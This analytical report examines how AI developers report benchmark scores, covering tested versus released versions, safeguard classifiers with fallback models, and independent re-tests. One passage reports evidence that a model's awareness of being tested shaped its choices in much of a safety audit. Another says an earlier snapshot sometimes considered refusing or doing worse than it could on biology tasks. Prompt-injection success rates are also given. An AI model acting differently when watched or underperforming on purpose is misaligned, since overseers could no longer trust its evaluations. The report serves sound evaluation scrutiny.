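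Once the names matched, Reuel and colleagues checked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt, the maximum output length, the reasoning setting, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of these settings, while the outside parties' reports contained 16.6% of them.

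Outside checks were also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences could come from an error, a changed model or a more generous test, and readers can't tell which without the settings.

These percentages describe the records that the system collected, so some fields may be empty because collection was imperfect, not because the developer left the information out. But it would take many collection errors to explain a figure as high as 96.5%. The main settings behind this measure also don't include whether safeguards were active, which is a bigger limitation for comparing tests with products. A record could pass the reproducibility check without showing whether the score came from a configuration that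 customers can use.

### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI's o1 system card, published in December 2024, was an early example of a mismatch. It reported tests on a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released, so readers could treat the scores as evidence about the released model only if they assumed that the later changes had made little difference.

The biology chapter of the Mythos 5 card requires a similar assumption, and the stakes are higher there. Anthropic concluded that the model was below but near CB-2, its threshold for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It also said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, so even a modest difference between two versions of the model could affect the conclusion.

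Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red-teaming, for the trials that measured how much the model helped people plan an attack, and for its automated tests on known threats. It never compared the snapshot directly with the final model. On a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, the snapshot still showed some tendency to consider refusing or doing worse than it could, although Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

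The most worrying single result came from an exercise that, according to Anthropic, used the final Mythos 5 rather than the earlier snapshot. Teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to design a defense for rice plants against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. A reader could easily miss which version was used, because a later passage groups this exercise with several others and says that participants "generally" used the earlier snapshot.

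STREAM accepts a brief qualitative estimate of the difference between versions, so for the automated tests, Anthropic might get full credit on that criterion for its one sentence saying it expects broadly similar abilities, even though that sentence doesn't report a measurement.

A tested version can also be stronger than the released one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the card for Anthropic's November models, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received an early version that was stronger at AI research and development than the released Mythos 5.2. METR's findings may therefore overstate what the released model can do in that field, even for a customer with approved access.

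### Labels and corrections

Developers label the configurations they test in different ways. Anthropic mostly uses product names, such as "Mythos 5" when the safeguards are off and "Fable 5" when they are on. For o1, OpenAI named the versions "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", after the stage of safety work. Its more recent cards tend to keep one name for the model and describe the effort level, safeguards or access programme separately. Anthropic's method is easier to follow in a table, while OpenAI's can convey more detail but only to people who read the notes.

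Fable 5 can hand a request to another model, called a fallback, so the product name doesn't always identify which model did the work. Anthropic handled this well in one case, when the outside tester Andon Labs ran Fable 5 on Vending-Bench. Anthropic reported in a footnote that no part of the test had triggered a fallback, so the results describe the underlying model alone.

The June card mislabeled figures for FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench as "Mythos", and Anthropic corrected them to "Fable" two days after publication. The classifiers rarely matter for ordinary coding, so the error probably didn't mislead readers about the model's ability. But until the correction, a company choosing a coding tool had reason to think the scores belonged to a model it couldn't buy.

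On June 25, Anthropic corrected the card's description of its own version of BenchCAD, a test of visual ability. The description had included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Outsiders could hardly have spotted the error because they had no access to those runs. In the same update, Anthropic changed its summary rating of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed chapter.

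The card for Mythos Preview had similar slips. A day after publishing it in April, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to the new model. The company deserves credit for listing such corrections at the front of each card, since readers might otherwise miss them. Because cards can change after publication, citations of their scores should include the edition.

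Some descriptions of capabilities are accurate but too broad. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic jointly described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model it had released. This reasonably describes the weights the two models share, but Fable 5.1's safeguards kept general users from much of this ability. Anthropic was clearer on this point in the June summary, where it stated that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

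A measure can also be hard to interpret even when its label is correct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, examines a figure in the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs of evaluation awareness. A judge model then scored each transcript of the behavioral audit from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

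Anthropic defines a score of 6 or more as meaning that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Taken literally, that definition implies that the model's belief that it was in a test influenced its behavior in over two fifths of the audit. But cheema found the wording confusing and the results incomplete, so the true rate is unclear. Anthropic also gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look better behaved than it is with real customers, or by how much.

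## One model measured with and without its safeguards

Testers have to run the same test with a safeguard on and off to measure how much it reduces a model's capabilities. Anthropic published a few such paired results in its June system card. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic also gave scores for Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. All figures are percentages.

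| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |

In the SWE-bench tests, a model fixes real problems in existing software, and the Pro version is harder. In Terminal-Bench, the model does coding tasks by typing commands. In OSWorld-Verified, it operates a computer desktop with a mouse and keyboard, and in Toolathlon, it uses software tools for office, shopping and data-analysis jobs.

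On every test except Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5. A company that wants a model for ordinary programming or office work can therefore treat the Mythos 5 scores as a fair guide to Fable 5's performance. On SWE-bench Pro, the safeguards lower the score by at most a fraction of a point, while Opus 4.8 scores nearly 11 points below Fable 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had matching average scores on Toolathlon, where each model attempted 108 tasks three times. Fable 5 solved 60 tasks on every attempt, compared with 63 for Mythos 5, but it solved 74 at least once, compared with 72 for Mythos 5. Safeguards are unlikely to make a model less consistent while also helping it solve more tasks, so these differences are probably due to chance.

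Terminal-Bench is different. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 there, which wiped out about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

### Estimating the share of work that Opus 4.8 did

A simple formula connects the three scores. If f is the share of tasks that fall back to the weaker model, the score of the deployed service should be a weighted average:

served score = (1 − f) × full score + f × fallback score

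Someone who knows all three scores can solve for f:

f = (full score − served score) ÷ (full score − fallback score)

On SWE-bench Pro, the formula gives 0.3 ÷ 11.1, or about 0.03, so Opus 4.8 would have done about 3% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it gives 3.7 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.70. But Anthropic counted the fallbacks on Terminal-Bench, and they occurred in 20.9% of trials, less than a third of the formula's estimate.

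Part of the error probably comes from noise, which the formula magnifies when the two models have similar scores. A one-point error in Fable 5's score moves the estimate of f by 0.09 on SWE-bench Pro, by 0.19 on Terminal-Bench and by more than 0.6 on OSWorld-Verified. Errors of this size are common. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and got 83%, while Harbor, which maintains the test's leaderboard, got 81% with the same scaffold and reasoning effort. An error that large would shift the Terminal-Bench estimate by nearly 0.4.

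The formula also assumes that one model does the whole task. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 began every task, and if a classifier triggered, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt. Opus 4.8 might benefit from Fable 5's work, or it might have trouble continuing Fable 5's plan.

Finally, the classifiers flag tasks on particular subjects, such as security, and Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may be much larger on those tasks than on the average one. If so, a small number of fallbacks could lower the score considerably.

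At the measured rate of f = 0.209, the calculation predicts a score of 86.9% for Fable 5, which is 2.6 points higher than its actual score. If the unflagged trials succeeded 88% of the time, as Mythos 5's did overall, the flagged ones must have succeeded only about 70% of the time, well below Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%. The flagged tasks could have been harder than average, or the handover could have lowered performance. But with 445 trials per model, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points even if the trials are independent, so chance could explain the whole discrepancy. Scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on just the flagged tasks would help distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic did not publish them.

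The formula still helps explain where a gap comes from. The gap between the full score and the served score equals f × (full score − fallback score), so a large gap requires both frequent fallbacks and a much weaker fallback model. On OSWorld-Verified, even a fallback on every task would have lowered the score by only about 1.6 points.

In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports another pair of scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version with 66 science and engineering tasks. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The older models differed by about three points on the same test, with Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%.

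Calculating f requires a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for the fallback model, which is missing here, but the formula gives a minimum. If the fallback model had failed every task it received, a gap of 5.1 points would mean that about 8% of attempts fell back. The real share was probably higher, since the fallback model must have solved some of those tasks.

Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single column of that card's summary table and gave them separate scores only on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This saves space, but for every other test, readers have to look up the description to learn which configuration produced the score.

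### Fallback compared with a plain block

A false alarm lowers the score much less when a fallback model takes over the task than when the service returns no answer. Suppose the classifiers flag 5% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. If Opus 4.8 takes over those tasks and does as well on them as it does on average, the service scores 79.7%, only 0.6 points below Mythos 5. If the service returns no answer and each blocked task counts as a failure, the score falls to 76.3%, a drop about seven times as large.

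The difference matters to developers because the Messages API blocks by default. On Terminal-Bench, where the measured rate was 20.9%, a developer who had not set up a fallback might get about 70% instead of Fable 5's published 84.3%, which applies to customers who have turned fallback on. The 70% estimate is probably somewhat low, since a developer could reword and retry some blocked tasks. It also assumes that the unflagged tasks are no easier or harder than the rest.

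### Tests run on only one configuration

Anthropic ran most of the June card's tests on one configuration, and its choice depended on the purpose of the test.

| Subject | Configuration tested |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Resistance to jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Responses to harmful requests | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
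| Malicious agentic tasks and prompt injection | Mythos 5 |
| Influence campaigns run by an agent | A helpful-only version |
| Main audit of the model's behavior | Mythos 5 |
| Smaller audit focused on misuse | Fable 5 |
| General capabilities | Mythos 5, Fable 5 or both, depending on the test |

Only Mythos 5 has scores on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields), the main mathematics and physics tests, and the life sciences capability tests. Only Fable 5 has scores on CursorBench (coding), AutomationBench (business software) and GDPval-AA (professional work). Outside companies ran those three tests on the version their own customers could buy.

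Readers who pair these results themselves can misjudge the effect of safeguards. On OfficeQA Pro, a test of finding and calculating figures from old US Treasury documents, Anthropic reports 67.1% for Mythos 5 and 57.9% for Fable 5. However, Anthropic supplied the documents as text when testing Mythos 5, while the data company Databricks supplied them as images when testing Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also did much worse with images, falling from 66.2% to 48.1%. In addition, Anthropic had the safeguard classifiers on when it obtained the score it labels "Mythos 5".

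Anthropic left out some Fable 5 scores because the safeguards would interfere. ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version, the form that a computer runs. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden checks, but the cyber classifiers block this kind of work, so Anthropic gave no separate result for Fable 5. On a test of reading figures from biology papers, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed worse because the biology classifiers flagged the images. It published Mythos 5's scores of 88.9% without tools and 90.7% with them, but not Fable 5's lower scores. Reading a published chart is usually harmless, so ordinary scientists would want to know about this loss in performance.

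At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests, so Opus 4.8's scores are probably the best available guide to what Fable 5 could do in those subjects. Opus 4.8 scored 86.2% on Anthropic's organic chemistry test, compared with 90.1% for Mythos 5. It scored 59.6% to Mythos 5's 66.7% on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and 68.8% to 79.8% on questions about biology patents. General users probably lost between 4 and 11 points on work like this, which would matter to a working biologist but is far less than the loss in exploit writing.

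For several safety topics, including harmful requests and child safety, the card does give results for both configurations. In one test, Anthropic sent single harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted how often the response avoided helping with the harm. Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error, because the new classifiers target a few specialised subjects rather than this broad set. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, a larger effect than the classifiers had on this test.

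In the test of influence campaigns, refusal training made a large difference to what the model would do. The helpful-only version met 67.1% of the success criteria in a simulated campaign to discourage voting and 46.8% in one to inflame social divisions. Versions with the full training refused almost from the first message.

### The objection to testing agents without safeguards

Anthropic left Fable 5's classifiers and fallback out of its agentic safety tests because a block would hide how the model itself would have responded. This makes sense for studying the model. Anthropic added that Fable 5 would inherit the measured behavior, with the classifiers and fallback as extra protection.

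The objection is that customers use the whole service, and part of their work may go to Opus 4.8, which behaves differently. Anthropic gave both models 61 malicious coding prompts, ten times each. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% and Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 would probably make the service a little safer on such requests, even before counting those that Opus 4.8's own classifiers would stop.

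The fallback to Opus 4.8 is designed to prevent misuse, but it may weaken protection against prompt injection. With separate protections against hidden instructions turned on, attacks in coding tasks succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 handled 20.9% of the work, as it did for part of each flagged trial on Terminal-Bench, the mixture formula would give a rate of about 0.8%, nearly double the rate for Mythos 5 alone. This is only an illustration, because the attacker in Anthropic's test was trained on the same scenarios, an advantage real attackers rarely have.

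Anthropic partly filled the gap with a smaller audit of Fable 5 with its production safeguards on. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 tried to get each tested model to cooperate with misuse in about 440 investigations. Fable 5 fell back in more than half of the transcripts, and overall it appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not run the same audit on Mythos 5 without safeguards, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the classifiers.

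### The gap in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, both conditions for a large gap are present, because the classifiers trigger almost every time and Opus 4.8 is much weaker at some of the work. These are Anthropic's results for the underlying models:

| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average achievements out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
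| OSS-Fuzz, at least some control over writing to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym, known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is widest for building exploits and much narrower for finding or reproducing flaws. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to trigger it. In OSS-Fuzz, it has to find a flaw without clues and then take as much control of the program as it can.

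For the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in version 147 of the browser. The model had to choose a useful crash and turn it into an attack that could copy a secret file. The model attacked the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defenses in the real product, so a success would not by itself have compromised an ordinary user's computer. Across 250 trials, Mythos 5 built 221 complete exploits. Opus 4.8 often gained control of some of the processor's working values but rarely turned that into a complete exploit.

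ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. When Anthropic ran the test on Fable 5 with safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns of the 300 allowed.

Anthropic inferred from this flagging that Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8, so it published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5 in the card. Even if the three attempts that the classifiers did not flag had reached Mythos 5's average, the formula would give Fable 5 about 5.6 achievements on ExploitBench, practically the same as Opus 4.8.

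The argument is weaker for the 27 turns before the switch, since Fable 5 might make progress that Opus 4.8 could build on. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's blocking-mode tests, so a useful head start is unlikely, but those tests didn't measure the two models working in sequence or include attempts to evade the safeguards.

The inference could also overstate what an ordinary user gets. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Opus 4.8 with all safeguards off, but the version customers use has cyber safeguards, which may block a request that Fable 5 passes on. Opus 4.8's score is therefore better read as an upper estimate for customers without special approval, at least if they aren't trying to break the safeguards. Outside testers found Fable 5's safeguards strong but not unbreakable.

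In September, the Firefox gap grew because the full model improved while the fallback stayed the same. Anthropic reported 98.0% for Mythos 5.1 and again gave no cyber capability scores for the public version, Fable 5.1. Flagged requests to Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, so the implied gap rose from about 80 points to 89. The newer Opus 5 scored 52.4%. If Anthropic had used Opus 5 with its safeguards off as the fallback, the gap would have been about 46 points.

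In November Anthropic still used Opus 4.8 as the security fallback for Fable 5.2, although Opus 5.5 was by then nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 at rediscovering published vulnerabilities. The gap between reported and publicly available capabilities therefore depends partly on which older model Anthropic considers safe to substitute.

### Astra's perfect score

On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the score was inflated because Astra's training data might have included the test's published flaws. It therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while using far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have learned them from a published solution.

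OpenAI labels the newer test's results, in a note below them, as reflecting Daybreak Blue access and not the default production configuration. The label presumably applies to the perfect score too, but that score appears earlier in the post, in a paragraph without the label. Someone who quotes only the headline figure can easily leave out this condition.

Astra's 100% also can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's published score, because the two companies measured different kinds of access. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off and the standard scaffold supplied by the test's creators, and warned that its results might not be comparable with scores obtained under other developers' deployed conditions. A Daybreak Blue customer still has some restrictions, though fewer than an ordinary Astra user. For an ordinary user, the 2.4% completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits in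 the Astra system card is more relevant.

### False alarms and trigger rates

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct interventions and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers were wrong.

Fallback rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. The June card reports fallbacks in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials, more than half of the transcripts in the misuse audit, and over 99% of attempts on ExploitBench. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan meals may never see a fallback, while a security researcher may see one every day. A flagged request may affect only one answer in a long chat, but early in an agentic task it can result in the weaker model doing most of the work.

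The card also reports that when Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API, the service refused only 0.01% of them. This is not the classifiers' false-alarm rate, because a request that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 answered would not count as a refusal. The service could therefore have a very low refusal rate and still send many harmless requests to its weaker model.

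Users quickly noticed the false alarms from the cybersecurity and biology filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples were spreading online and that the filters "appear quite sensitive". It accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the filters and noted that users were notified when one triggered.

Making a safeguard visible to users can lead to more false positives. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's apology for the hidden safeguard on AI development. Anthropic explained that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard is easier to work around, so Anthropic expected the replacement to catch more harmless requests until it had improved the classifiers. It said it was also adjusting the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often, and it gave users ways to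 report mistakes.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its rules as well as its classifiers. It began to allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, since the people who have a program's source code are often its defenders. It continued to block the same search in compiled programs, which it associates more with attackers. The drop in interventions therefore comes partly from permitting more work and partly from fewer mistaken interventions in work that was already permitted.

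Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards blocked harmless security work. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's had, but more than those of Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable. This test is a better guide to customers' experience than an exploit benchmark because it uses real traffic, although the language model may have misclassified some sessions.

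Axios reported that Anthropic expected its September changes to reduce interventions on medical or biology questions by 85%, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

The 55% fall in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was in addition to the September reductions, but the percentages can't simply be multiplied. The September figures cover particular subjects and, for cybersecurity, only some users, while the 55% figure compares blocks in early use of the two models. All of them are relative reductions, so they don't show what share of sessions Fable 5.2 still interrupts. Even a much lower average block rate would leave the gap in exploit writing almost unchanged, because Fable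 5.2's classifiers still block that work on purpose.

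## Outside re-tests and experiments on test conditions

Outside testers can't switch off Fable 5's safeguards, but they can run any released model and compare their results with those the developer announced. Two such comparisons drew wide attention in 2025 because the gaps were so large. In both, the announced score came from a different version of the model than the one released to the public.

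### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 and announced that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2% for the next-best model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a lot of computation on each problem. The public also learned that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about the funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

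OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. The lower figure was therefore already public, but OpenAI had promoted the higher one. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that newer OpenAI models already did better than o3 by the time of the re-test.

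According to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computation. Epoch AI was guessing, since it could not see how OpenAI had run its test. Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, provides firmer evidence. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 the preview of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The foundation tested the released model the following April, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the foundation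 left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks answered first tended to be easier.

OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, and it offered customers less computation than the preview had used. The preview's training had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on it. Because these changes came together, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each one contributed to the drop.

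ARC Prize added a note about the new version to the top of its December post. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest, and rescales old scores to account for this. So neither 25% nor 10% was a good measure of how much of the mathematics o3 could do, though the difference between them still needs explaining. Epoch AI has since tested Fable 5 on the second version, using Epoch AI's standard scaffold and maximum effort. The model scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

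### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In its April 2025 launch message for Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", but it released a different version for download.

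After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating. In these, according to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Meta said that it often experiments with variants and had optimized this one for conversation. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

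LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also updated its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion. Meta had disclosed the difference in the words "experimental chat", but few readers would have understood from them that they could not download the model that had earned that rating.

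Not all of Meta's figures had this problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Meta reported 69.8% for Maverick and Epoch AI measured 67%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Developers' figures beside independent ones

The Maverick result comes from Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' GPQA scores with its own. None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight developers reported a slightly higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average difference was only about 0.7 points. With a standard error of two to three points per model, the comparison would miss small exaggerations, but it does rule out a gap on GPQA like the one found for o3. GPQA is also simple to run, with multiple-choice questions and no tools, so a developer and an outsider could differ on few settings.

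The agreement is less consistent for newer models and harder tests. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic did. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the same as in Anthropic's system card, but 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, nearly four points below Anthropic's figure. Vals AI used maximum effort and Anthropic used high effort, which might be expected to raise Vals AI's scores, unless the longer thinking ran into time limits.

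Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, while Anthropic reports 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions, but most of the six-point difference probably comes from how the two companies ran or graded the test, because Opus 4.8 also scored about four points lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in Anthropic's. Opus 4.8 scored more than seven points below Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's test, and so under 46%, while Anthropic reports 49.8% for it.

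Independent testers also disagree with each other. For Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 91.4%, while Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0%. This gap is larger than the one between Vals AI and Anthropic on Fable 5, so a difference of a few points from a developer's figure is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, investigated such differences more closely in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran every model on the benchmark with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line, then ran OpenAI's models again in Codex, OpenAI's own tool. All figures are percentages.

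| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not tested | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not tested | 51.6 |

Most of the shortfall for OpenAI's models disappears when they run in OpenAI's own tool. For Opus 4.6, the independent score is higher than Anthropic's. The choice of scaffold also reverses a ranking. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 on Terminus-2. The second column is more relevant to a company that uses Codex, and the first to a company with its own simple scaffold.

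Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.1 also differed from OpenAI's, at 68% compared with 76.3%, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, which improved scores significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI's own setup therefore probably caused some of the earlier gap between its scores and the developers'.

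Independent rankings avoid some of these problems by combining many tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the organization's overall index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across effort levels and providers, so its index measures models at their best settings rather than their default ones.

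Readers also need to check which edition of an index a score comes from. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and listed it at 62 in September, when Fable 5.1 launched at 66. A later Artificial Analysis page lists Fable 5.1 at 50. A drop of that size almost certainly reflects a new edition of the index, not a weaker model.

Some outside figures match a system card because both report the same measurement. Anthropic's system card and Artificial Analysis (2026) both give Fable 5 a rating of 1932 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Artificial Analysis ran the test, with early access from Anthropic, and Anthropic copied the result into its card. The rating is therefore independent of Anthropic's own testing, but the card doesn't add a second measurement that confirms it.

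### How testers count refusals and fallbacks

Testers have to decide how to score tasks that Fable 5's classifiers flag. Artificial Analysis accepts the fallback model's answer, so its score measures the whole service. It recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its June index, mostly on science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, because a benchmark has a larger share of difficult science than ordinary use does.

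Vals AI published percentage scores calculated in two ways, one accepting answers from the fallback model and the other counting every task that used that model as a failure.

| Model and test | Fallback accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |
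| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |

The choice hardly affects the Vals Index, which covers general business tasks, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The first column applies to customers who have turned on fallback, and the second to those who use the Messages API with its default settings.

The two Fable 5.1 scores also allow an estimate of the success rate on flagged attempts. On Terminal-Bench, fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 attempts. Counting these as failures removes 16 successes, so about 70% of the flagged attempts succeeded, compared with 86% of the rest. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 also implied a rate of about 70% for flagged attempts, so that earlier estimate was probably not just chance.

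On SRE Bench, which tests the ability to keep online services running, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and 32 of those 195 (16%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 worked alone on the other 67 and solved 28 (42%). As on Terminal-Bench, the flagged tasks may simply have been harder.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help from Opus 4.8. On these, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Across all tasks, with Opus 4.8's contributions included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. Comparing only the unassisted tasks is the best of the three methods for judging the underlying model, but it excludes the subjects that the classifiers target, so it can't measure how good the model is at them.

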